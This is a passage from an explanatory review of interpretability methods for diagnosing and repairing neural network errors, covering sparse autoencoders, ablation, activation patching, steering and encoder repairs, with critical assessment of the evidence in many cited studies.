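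An autoencoder can also merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose the network represents a husky as (1, 0) and a wolf as (0, 1), and the autoencoder has a single latent with the direction (1, 1)/√2. It reconstructs both animals as (0.5, 0.5), so anyone looking only at the latent will conclude that the network conflates them. But a readout with weights (1, −1) on the network's original activations still scores the husky +1 and the wolf −1. The whole difference between the animals is in the reconstruction error, which is (0.5, −0.5) for the husky and (−0.5, 0.5) for the wolf.

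If the term with e in the logit formula accounts for much of the difference, the latents don't explain the answer. This can happen even when the average reconstruction is good. Sharma's autoencoder reproduced 99.78% of the variance in the network's activations, but a readout can depend on differences much smaller than the rest.

Some latents in these studies respond to more than one feature. One latent in Sharma's study responded to both rear landing gear and engines, and its 50 strongest activations all came from Boeing 737s. In SAEfarer, one latent activated most strongly on text about the space shuttle, but it also activated more weakly on "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. SAEfarer's rankings weight weak and strong activations equally, so articles like that one count as much as those about spacecraft.

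Retraining the autoencoder can also change the result. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on the same layer of DINOv2 from different random starting weights. In one case, a latent in one autoencoder matched a latent in another, but removing each from the network had measurably different effects. The difference remained when the researchers left out the most influential image. One pair can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to repeat a diagnosis with a second autoencoder before attributing an error to a particular latent.

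## When does a diagnosis identify a cause?

Someone who says that a network called a husky a wolf "because of the snow" may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The claim may be that snow is more common among the misclassified huskies, that removing the network's snow feature changes its answer, that snow explains this error better than anything else does, or that the training photographs taught the network to rely on snow.

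### Four claims

| Claim | In the husky example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A feature goes with the errors | The snow feature is stronger in huskies called wolves than in other huskies | Error rates with and without the feature, on new photographs |
| Changing it changes the output | Setting the snow feature to zero turns "wolf" into "husky" | An intervention on the network or the photograph |
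| It explains this error better than the alternatives | Removing snow corrects the error, and comparable changes to other features don't | The same intervention on rival features and on correctly classified inputs |
| Training made it so for a stated reason | The network relies on snow because most training wolves stood in snow | Networks retrained on data that differ only in this respect |

The first claim can be true without the second. If people photograph huskies in snow from further away, the network may fail because the dogs look small rather than because of the snow. The second claim can be true without the first because changing a feature enough can flip an answer even when that feature is equally strong in all huskies.

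The third claim doesn't establish the fourth. A network might give snow a large weight because the training wolves stood in snow, or because someone labelled huskies in snow as wolves. The weights could be the same in both cases, but the first problem calls for more varied photographs and the second for corrected labels.

Testing the fourth claim usually requires retraining the network, preferably from several random starting points, so researchers seldom do it. Influence functions, which InfEmbed uses, only estimate the effect of leaving out a training example. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem because they had themselves added the blue square to the training photographs.

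### What a feature responds to

All four claims assume that the feature represents snow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats any description of what part of a network does as a hypothesis that researchers have to test separately.

People often name a sparse autoencoder's latent after the parts of pictures where it is most active. This can mislead in a vision transformer because attention mixes information from the whole picture, so something in one place can activate a latent in another. For example, in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied a CLIP image encoder and found a latent, which they named "Despair", that was most active on a patch of background floor. When they traced this activation back through the network, the patches that contributed most showed spilled pills.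 The latent responded only when the pills appeared with a frowning face.

To check such results, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches of the original, most important first. A latent's activation recovered faster when patches were ranked by their traced contribution than by how active the latent was in each patch. A mostly blank image is unlike an ordinary photograph, but this affects the tests of both rankings.

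Most latents don't have this problem. The researchers inspected the first 100 latents at each layer by eye. Mismatches were rare before the ninth layer and most common at the 22nd, where they affected about 14% of the latents inspected. Still, a latent that is most active on the snow around a husky may be responding to a sled elsewhere in the picture rather than to the snow.

Features that occur together are also hard to tell apart. Suppose snow and pale backgrounds always appear together in the photographs. The error rate is then the same for both, and a method that selects the best predictor of failure may pick either one. The readout may also divide its weight between the two features, so that each seems to account for half the error. To separate them, we need photographs that contain only one of the two, such as a husky on pale sand or in snow at dusk.

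### Several changes that each correct the error

In the invented logit example, "wolf" was ahead of "husky" by 0.45, and setting the snow feature to zero corrected the error. Raising the blue-eyes feature by 0.65 corrects it too. Each unit of that feature lowers the difference by 0.7, so the result is

0.45 − 0.7 × 0.65 = −0.005

We could therefore say that the photograph has too much snow or that the dog's eyes aren't blue enough. To choose between these explanations, we have to compare this photograph with photographs of huskies that the network classifies correctly. If those show equally blue eyes but hardly any snow, the snow sets this photograph apart. If they have just as much snow but an eye feature of 3 instead of 2, the weaker eye feature sets it apart.

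The opposite problem is that several features may each be enough to cause the error. Removing only one of them changes nothing, as with the two snow filters that leave-one-out missed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that this systematically biases interpretability research, because most of the field's causal tests check whether changing one component changes the output. Backup components can hide a cause in the same way.

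Even a large change in the output may reveal little about where a behaviour comes from. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested an earlier method for making Alpaca-7B, a language model from 2023, answer more truthfully. The model has 1,024 attention heads, units that perform attention in parallel. The method trained a probe on each head, chose the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones, and added a vector to their outputs. When Wang and Veitch applied it to 16 random heads instead, it often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that the model represented truthfulness in the chosen heads.

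However, the method calculated its vectors from the same activations it used to choose the heads. Heads with low probe accuracy may therefore have received poor vectors, which would make them look unimportant. To make the comparison fairer, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but random sets of 16 often did just as well.

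They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the 24 are typical, editing any one of about 200 heads would be enough. Training an edit at one location can evidently give the model a behaviour that it didn't previously produce there. Similarly, an edit may correct an error at a place where the error didn't arise.

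### Localization and editing

Researchers had already found a gap between these two questions for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using a method called causal tracing. The method adds noise to the words that name the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at one place in the network and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

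effect = P(right answer, with noise and restored activations) − P(right answer, with noise)

If the effect is large, the restored activations carry information about the fact. It seems natural to edit the fact at the layer where the effect is largest.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that the model knew. They used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

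These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average over 96% of the largest possible improvement, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The last layer may also account for much of the 94.7%. But the high success rate supports the same conclusion, since edits worked even at layers where tracing had found little of the fact.

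The researchers also made the editing task more like tracing by adding noise to the input and training the edit to restore the right answer. The tracing effect was now related to editing success, but the choice of layer still mattered much more. Tracing shows where information about an answer passes through the network, which isn't necessarily where a change can override that answer.

Tracing an error backwards one link at a time can also lead to a feature that has no overall effect on the answer. Suppose a later feature B copies an earlier feature A, and the network's score is B − A. Changing A changes B, and changing B alone changes the score. But changing A leaves the score at zero, because B changes by the same amount. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, where information can usually take many routes around any single component. To claim that an early filter led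 to the answer "wolf" by activating the snow feature, we therefore have to change the filter and check whether the answer changes.

Studying only the components that affect the answer would go too far the other way. Mueller gives the example of Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier analysis had found a feature that promotes the next item but had not shown how the model computes that item. Mueller measured effects on this feature instead of on the answer and found a chain that starts with detectors for single numbers, followed by detectors for increasing sequences. This kind of analysis could show what produces the snow feature, and a separate test would show whether that feature matters for the error.

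### Activations that the network never produces

Ablation can change an answer by putting the network in a state that no real input would cause. Mueller notes that researchers generally don't consider setting an activation to zero principled unless zero is its normal value, as it is for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Setting an activation to its average can also be unrealistic, since a feature that is always either 0 or 2 may have an average of 1, a value that never occurs.

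Activation patching takes the replacement from a real run. For a husky photographed once on grass and once in snow, it works as follows:

1. We run the network on the photograph with grass and store the activation of one component.
2. We run the network on the photograph with snow.
3. We repeat the second run with the stored activation in place of the component's own.

If the answer changes from "wolf" to "husky", the component responds to some difference between the photographs, and that difference affects the answer. The new activation is realistic by itself, but its combination with the rest of the second run may not be.

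The risk grows when researchers patch only part of a component. A feature may correspond to a direction v in the component's activations, with length 1. To patch only this direction from photograph A into photograph B, we compute

h_new = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three activations and returns x:

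h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Patching either one alone therefore does not change the output. The third activation carries the input to the output.

Now suppose we patch along the direction that combines them equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 3. The activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This direction seems to carry the input, although neither part of it does. The difference in the first activation has changed the second from 0 to 1, a value it never has in a normal run.

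Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. It had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The right answer is "Mary", whose logit was on average about 3.5 higher than John's. The researchers patched in activations from a sentence with the first two names in the opposite order and measured how much of this lead disappeared.

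They compared two places in the network. One was inside an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. Earlier research had found that this layer contributed little to this task. The other was the residual stream, the running total that skip connections carry from layer to layer.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
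| One direction found by a search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without the part that can't affect later layers | 13.5% | 127.5% |

A negative figure means that the patch increased Mary's lead over John, and a figure above 100% means that John was ahead on average. In the MLP layer, patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without the corresponding part, as we would expect if the model used that direction.

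Such misleading directions are easy to find because this layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues also considered whether the layer might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel. They thought this unlikely because their argument predicts a misleading direction in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit ROME makes. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where the model apparently didn't store them.

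### Changes that only favour an answer

A change to a network can correct every error without affecting what caused the errors. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model almost always answered "entailment", meaning that the statement follows, so it was right about nearly all the statements that did follow and wrong about all the contradictions.

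The researchers computed the difference between the model's average activations for right and wrong answers. They then added this vector to a late layer, a technique called steering. When they did this only for questions about contradictions, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. To test whether the model could now reason about contradictions, they added the same vector on 500 questions whose correct answer was "entailment". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and in all 298 errors the model answered "contradiction".

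Other experiments also suggested that the vector merely favoured one label. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the logit for "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as steering. Adding the vector only at the final label corrected all the errors, while adding it only during the reasoning before the label corrected none. Random vectors of the same length did not change the answers, so this control alone would have made the vector look like a specific repair.

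A table in Yuan and Vlachos's paper conflicts with their conclusion that no strength of steering corrected the contradictions without ruining the other answers. It shows 100% accuracy on the whole dataset at strengths of 0.25 to 1.0, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used in the main tests. If the table is right, weaker steering did not ruin the other answers. The result is therefore convincing only for the stronger steering.

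### Corrections found by chance

The more features someone tries, the more likely it is that one of them corrects the error. If each of k features corrects a given error with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a sparse readout uses 25 features per class, about as many as Wong and colleagues' did. If each feature independently has a 0.01 probability of correcting the error, at least one will correct it 22% of the time. With a dense readout that uses all 2,048 features, the figure is 87%, even if the probability for each feature is only 0.001.

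Setting the feature to zero does correct the answer in these cases. But when the wrong class is only slightly ahead, zeroing even a feature that has little to do with the mistake can correct the answer. Real features aren't independent, so the percentages illustrate the problem rather than estimate its size.

A second set of errors can reveal this problem. If each of 25 features has a 0.01 probability of correcting a given error by chance, searching all 25 for each of 100 errors finds a correction for about 22 of them, usually with different features for different errors. A single feature chosen beforehand corrects only about one of the 100. If the snow feature, chosen using other errors, corrects 30 of 100 new ones, chance is not a plausible explanation.

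*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with entirely random weights. When this model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this to some extent.

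Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations, but an effect can be far above chance and still be no larger than in a network with random weights. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks.

This control is less useful for explaining errors, because a randomised classifier makes different errors. We could instead take correctly classified photographs in which the right class scores only slightly higher than the next, and count how often removing one feature makes the answer wrong. If this happens as often as removing one feature corrects an error, most of the corrections probably happen because the scores were close.

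### A case of layers blamed for confusions

Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, traced a network's errors to particular layers and then tested that choice against every alternative. The network was a ResNet-18 that misclassified 452 of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Pasichnyk divided it into seven groups of layers, measured how strongly the loss on these errors would respond to a small change in each group's weights (the gradient norm), and called the three groups with the largest values the "problem layers".

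Pasichnyk then assigns common confusions to these layers in a table and gives each a "root cause". For example, the table attributes horses misclassified as birds to the first layer because "green background dominates". The evidence doesn't support Pasichnyk's claim that each error has a "causal explanation". A large gradient means that changing a layer's weights would strongly affect the loss, not that those weights caused the error. The paper also doesn't report an experiment that replaces the green background behind a horse.

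The paper also reports no gradients for correctly classified photographs, and those gradients might rank the layers in the same way. The results for a second network make this more likely. Pasichnyk trained that network with a different optimisation method, and it made 647 errors, but the same three groups ranked highest. Pasichnyk concludes that the ranking reflects the architecture. If so, the ranking is unlikely to explain why a network confuses a particular horse with a bird.

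An earlier version of the paper claimed that the ranking shows which layers to retrain. Retraining the three problem groups corrected 55 errors and caused 49 new ones on the same test photographs Pasichnyk had used for the diagnosis. If each of these 104 changes were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a net gain of six or more would occur about three times in ten.

Pasichnyk then retrained all 35 combinations of three groups, starting from another network with 453 errors. The combination chosen from the diagnosis ranked 11th, with a net gain of 7, compared with 18 for the best. A random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. Pasichnyk withdrew the claim about selecting layers, and the paper's full title includes the phrase "an Exhaustive Negative Result". But the paper still contains the table of root causes and the words "causal explanation".

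Pasichnyk argues that two weaker findings still hold. Combinations that included the top-ranked group corrected 6.2 errors on average, while combinations without it added 1.4. The ranking also seemed to show which layers not to retrain, since retraining the three lowest-ranked groups together added 14 errors. The second finding is less reliable than Pasichnyk suggests, because one of those three groups appears in all three of the best combinations and another appears in the second best. Both findings come from inspecting the results for a single network, so they need to be tested on another one.

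### A test protocol

These problems suggest a series of tests for the hypothesis that snow makes the network call huskies wolves:

1. **Fix the hypothesis in advance.** Use half of the errors to choose the feature, the change and the result that would count as success. For example, we might predict that lowering the snow feature to its average for huskies on grass will correct at least a quarter of the errors.
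2. **Use held-out errors.** Make the change on the other half. Mueller also recommends testing on data that differ in controlled ways from the data that led to the hypothesis.
3. **Change random features too.** Choose features that are about as active in these photographs. If we searched for the best change to the snow feature, we should search equally hard for the best change to each of the others, as Wang and Veitch did for random heads.
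4. **Count the damage to correct predictions.** Make the same change for correctly classified huskies, for wolves in snow, and for unrelated classes.
5. **Edit the photographs.** Replace the snow with grass and leave the dog as it is. In other copies, replace the snow with more snow from another photograph, to check that the editing itself doesn't change the answer. Also add snow to photographs of huskies that the network gets right.

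If changing the feature corrects 40 of 100 held-out errors, changing random features corrects about 5, and replacing the snow with grass also corrects many, we have good evidence for the second and third claims. If only changing the feature corrects errors, the feature probably responds to something other than snow. If only editing the snow corrects them, the network may use several features that respond to snow.

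If the change makes the network misclassify many wolves in snow as huskies, as it could in the logit example, it is a bad repair, but the diagnosis may still be right. If the change also makes the network misclassify unrelated images, such as teapots, it may be disrupting the network in general.

To test the fourth claim, we would need to retrain the network on photographs in which huskies and wolves appear in snow equally often. We would also need to retrain a second network on equally many photographs with the original imbalance, to rule out an effect of retraining itself.

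Few diagnoses will pass all these tests, and many don't need to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a model, worth having if it helps people predict and control a system. By this standard, knowing only that errors are more common in snow is useful, because a person can then check photographs of huskies in snow. A change that reliably corrects errors can also be useful before anyone knows why it works.

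However, a partial diagnosis becomes less useful when conditions change. If errors are more common in snow only because people photograph dogs in snow from further away, checking the snowy photographs will help as long as they keep doing so. When someone uses the network on close-ups of dogs in snow and distant shots of dogs on grass, people will check the wrong photographs.

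## Do repairs based on a diagnosis work?

The encoder needs to change if it has lost the distinction between two features. A new readout may be enough if the encoder keeps the distinction but the network doesn't use it. If overlapping features cause the error, giving the network more room to represent them separately should help. Each repair also tests its diagnosis, but a higher score alone doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

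### What a successful repair proves

A working network gets far more answers right than wrong, so a repair can add more errors than it removes even if it breaks only a small share of the right answers. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a study of language models that act as agents, therefore reports the share of failures that a repair corrects separately from the share of successes that it breaks. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs. A repair that corrects 40% of the errors and breaks 5% of the right answers would remove 40 errors and add 45.

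A net gain isn't enough to support a diagnosis either. As in the tests of the snow hypothesis, the repair should correct new errors of the diagnosed kind much more often than an equally large random change does. If it corrects all kinds of errors equally often, the network may just have needed more training.

The random change matters most when researchers search for the pairs that an encoder represents as most alike. Some of those pairs are represented as so similar only because of quirks in that encoder's weights, so almost any change to the weights would move them apart.

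### Restoring a lost distinction

Because CLIP seemed to lose visual details, *Eyes Wide Shut?* added a second image encoder, DINOv2, to LLaVA, a vision-language model from 2023. The first version added the two encoders' features together in different proportions. With 75% DINOv2, the share of MMVP pairs that LLaVA got right rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8.

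They then kept the two sets of patch tokens separate and gave the language model both, interleaved by position in the picture. This raised the MMVP score to 16.7% without harming instruction following. In LLaVA-1.5, the gain was smaller and had a cost:

| Encoders | Image width in pixels | MMVP pairs correct | General questions (MMBench) | Text in pictures (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 336 | 24.7% | 67.7 | 61.3 |
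| CLIP and DINOv2 | 224 | 28.0% | 61.6 | 55.3 |
| CLIP and DINOv2 | 336 | 31.3% | 65.4 | 58.7 |

The best result is ten more correct pairs out of 150. The original LLaVA still scored below random guessing (25%) after the repair, so a change that only made its answers more random could also have raised its score.

Two comparisons partly address other explanations for the gain. Larger images more than doubled the number of tokens in the original LLaVA but raised its MMVP score only to 6.0%, so extra tokens alone don't explain the gain. When the researchers replaced DINOv2 with MAE, another encoder trained without captions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 27.3%, one pair fewer than with DINOv2. This matters because DINOv2, unlike MAE, had helped to select the pairs. But the researchers didn't test a second encoder trained on captions, which would show whether the gain came from visual detail or just from having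 two encoders.

The gain also doesn't prove that CLIP had lost the distinctions. A model that combined the same frozen CLIP encoder with a newer language model matched half of these pairs correctly, so DINOv2 may have supplied information that CLIP's patch tokens already contained in a form that was harder to extract.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, retrained CLIP's image encoder instead of adding another. They started from unCLIP, an image generator that tries to reconstruct a picture from its CLIP embedding. If the reconstructed dog faces the wrong way, the embedding probably doesn't represent direction clearly. They froze the generator and adjusted the encoder E to reduce the average of

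‖ε − ε_G(x_t, t, E(x))‖²

Here x_t is the picture x with noise ε added, t sets the amount of noise, and ε_G is the generator's estimate of that noise. The more information E(x) contains about the picture, the better the generator can separate the picture from the noise. Freezing the generator keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, so CLIP's text encoder still works with them.

The retrained encoder matched 44 of the 135 CLIP-blind test pairs to their captions (32.6%), up from 26 (19.3%). Random guessing would match about 34. On orientation, the score fell from two of 15 pairs to none, though 15 pairs are too few for this to mean much. When Li and colleagues put their encoder into LLaVA-1.5, the model's MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 31.3%, and its scores on most other tests rose slightly. An earlier method, DIVA, had improved CLIP less but gave LLaVA-1.5 the same MMVP score.

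The cost appears when CLIP classifies photographs by comparing them with class names:

| Encoder | CLIP-blind pairs | ImageNet | Car models | Aircraft models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 19.3% | 75.5% | 77.9% | 31.7% |
| DIVA | 25.9% | 75.5% | 78.0% | 31.6% |
| GenHancer | 31.9% | 40.2% | 21.0% | 7.2% |
| un2CLIP | 32.6% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 22.0% |

GenHancer, another method from 2025, got only one fewer pair right than un2CLIP but did far more damage, which the score on pairs alone would not show. Li and colleagues attribute their own method's losses to classification tests on which an encoder scores better by ignoring detail. This explanation doesn't fit the results for cars and aircraft well, because those tests require telling similar car or aircraft models apart. The image embeddings may instead have moved away from the embeddings of the class names. A probe trained on the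 new embeddings would help show whether they still distinguish the classes.

These pairs were extreme cases for one version of CLIP, so it would be useful to compare the gain with the effect of an undirected change. The closest comparison is a version of un2CLIP with a randomly initialised layer between encoder and generator. It used the same images, but its score fell to 16.3%, so training on those images doesn't help by itself. However, the random layer may have pushed the encoder in a harmful direction, so a fairer comparison would continue CLIP's ordinary training on the same images. The un2CLIP method also improved OpenCLIP and SigLIP, two encoders that weren't used to select the pairs, which makes it less likely that the selection explains the whole gain.

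### Using a distinction that is already there

In federated training, several devices train copies of one network on their own data, and a server repeatedly averages the copies' weights. The averaged network does badly when the devices hold different classes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) asks whether averaging destroys what the devices have learned or leaves it in a form that the final layer can't use. ("FedAvg" is federated averaging, and "non-IID" here means that the devices hold different kinds of data.)

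The researchers divided CIFAR-10 among ten devices, either evenly or very unevenly. After training, they froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on 200 photographs, 20 from each class. They also trained a probe on the same frozen representations using the full training set. They did this for dense networks and for sparse ones, in which nearly all the weights became zero during training.

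| Network | Division of data | Original accuracy | Final layer retrained | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Even | 68.3% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Sparse | Uneven | 43.1% | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Dense | Even | 74.2% | 62.7% | 74.2% |
| Dense | Uneven | 49.9% | 60.7% | 65.8% |

Retraining the final layer on 200 balanced photographs lowered the accuracy of the control networks, which had been trained on evenly divided data. The other networks' gain of about ten points therefore isn't a general benefit of retraining on balanced photographs, which supports the diagnosis that their final layer was at fault. The dense control lost 11.5 points, so retraining the final layer without a diagnosis could greatly reduce a network's accuracy.

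After retraining, the sparse network was still 15 points below its control's original accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that the earlier layers are damaged too, but most of the remaining gap probably comes from having only 200 photographs to learn from, because the sparse network's probe came within four points of the control's. In the dense networks, the probes differ by more than eight points, which suggests more damage to the representations.

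The researchers didn't retrain a different layer on the same 200 photographs. If that had worked equally well, the gain would be weaker evidence that the fault lay in the final layer. They also report only overall accuracy after the repair. Before the repair, the sparse network recognised 82.1% of birds and no cats, so retraining may have improved some classes at the expense of others.

Another of their tests is less informative. For each class, even cats, they found a small part of the network that could correctly classify nearly all of that class's photographs by itself. But a part that labeled every photograph "cat" would also pass the test for cats.

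Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, repaired a readout without retraining. They wanted CLIP to distinguish real objects from look-alikes, such as a real alligator from a toy or drawing of one. They collected about 1,200 images in 16 categories. In each category, they subtracted the real objects' average embedding from the look-alikes', and they averaged these differences into one direction, d. When testing on alligators, they calculated d from the other 15 categories, so d could work only if the difference between real objects and look-alikes carried over between categories.

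CLIP normally chooses between two descriptions, with embeddings p_look and p_real, by comparing each with the image embedding e. Cohen and colleagues moved the descriptions in opposite directions along d. Apart from the scaling of the vectors, the image counts as a look-alike if

e · [(1 − α)(p_look − p_real) + 2αd] > 0

where α is the size of the shift. The image embedding stays the same, so any improvement comes from using information that it already contained. The best pair of descriptions was right 81% of the time before the shift and 89% after it. Using d without any description gave 88%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several shifts and thresholds and reported the best.

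The direction also improved searches of a collection of 12 million web images. For the query "a photo of a real" followed by the object's name, the share of correct images among the top five rose from 66.3% to 83.3%. For "an image of an object that looks like a" followed by the name, it rose from 45.5% to 60.0%. Moving too far along the direction sometimes led to images of something else. The researchers didn't measure the effect on unrelated queries.

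They didn't compare d with random directions either, though they did show that equally large steps in opposite directions make results more real or more look-alike. This is evidence against the idea that any disturbance would help, but it doesn't establish what d represents. Many of the look-alikes were drawings, toys and statues, so d may partly represent artistic style or a plain background, which would carry over between categories just as well. Photographs of lifelike models in natural settings would be a harder test.

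### Giving overlapping features more room

If features interfere because they share neurons, spreading them over more neurons should reduce the errors. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested this without giving the network more non-zero weights. They split each neuron in a partly trained network into several smaller ones and divided its incoming weights among them. For example, a neuron with four inputs becomes two neurons with two inputs each. Each new neuron also needs a copy of the outgoing weights, so they removed the smallest weights to keep the total the same. They then trained the original and expanded networks for the same length of time.

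The first test used a logic task in which the features are known. The input has 32 values, arranged in eight groups of four, and the answer is "yes" if all four values in at least one group are true. One version of the split kept each group together, and another divided the inputs at random. For photographs, where the true features are unknown, the grouping was a guess based on the network's weights.

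| Task | Neurons before the split | No split | Split by features | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic task | 8 | 78.7% | 99.4% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |

In the logic task, the random split produced about half the gain, and knowledge of the features produced the rest. In the photograph tasks shown here, which used CLIP embeddings as inputs, the guessed features gave no advantage over a random split. The gain also nearly disappeared once the network had enough neurons.

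A random split also reduces overlap, however, so it isn't a neutral comparison. Two groups can interfere in a neuron only if the neuron receives all eight of their inputs. If a split sends each input to one of two new neurons at random, a given new neuron receives all eight with probability 1/2⁸. Since there are twice as many neurons, the expected number of such overlaps falls to 2/2⁸ = 1/128 of what it was. But the split also separates inputs that belong together, keeping all four inputs of a group in the same new neuron only one time in eight. This may explain why splitting by features works better in the logic task.

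A more informative comparison used a network with as many neurons and non-zero weights as the split network, but gave the new neurons the same inputs. It generally did worse than the split network, so extra neurons don't explain the whole gain. This supports the idea that overlap limits accuracy in very small networks. But Kong and colleagues measured accuracy on all inputs without first identifying errors caused by overlap, so their result doesn't show whether overlap explains a particular confusion, or which previously correct answers became wrong after the split.

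### Repairs tested against random directions

Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, ran the comparison with random changes on language models. The models had to decide whether to answer a request, call an external tool, ask for more information or decline. Li and Li used a confusion matrix to find common errors, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined. For each kind of error, they trained a probe to detect when the model was likely to make it. When the probe detected such a case, they added a vector to the model's activations to push the model towards the right decision.

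For three models, the vector, its strength and the probe's threshold were fixed before the test set was opened. Each vector was then compared with 59 random vectors of the same length, and it did better than all of them. A vector no better than random would come first among the 60 about 1.7% of the time.

With four possible decisions, however, a model can abandon one wrong decision for another. The rates that Li and Li report correspond to these counts:

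| Model | Errors of the chosen kind | Changed to the right decision | Changed to another wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 38 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 37 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 17 | 10 |

The researchers declined to call the changes to Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B repairs, because the samples were too small for them to be confident that enough of the changed decisions were right.

An earlier test on Phi-3.5 shows why we should count broken decisions separately from the net gain. The vectors produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but they also broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions they were applied to. Random vectors produced a net gain of 14 in the same test, probably because the probe selected cases in which the model was usually wrong, so many changes were improvements. We therefore can't credit the whole gain of 55 to the diagnosis.

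The probe's success at a layer was also a poor predictor of whether a repair would work there. The probe detected the errors about equally well across the middle layers, but the effect of adding a vector fell sharply across them.

The vector may have beaten random vectors simply because Qwen3-8B was too inclined to call tools. If so, lowering the score for that decision should help as much as changing the model's activations. Li and Li adjusted the output scores directly and got nearly the same net gain. Of the errors where the model's decision changed, the vector corrected 73% and the score adjustment corrected 64%, but so few changed that the difference could be due to chance.
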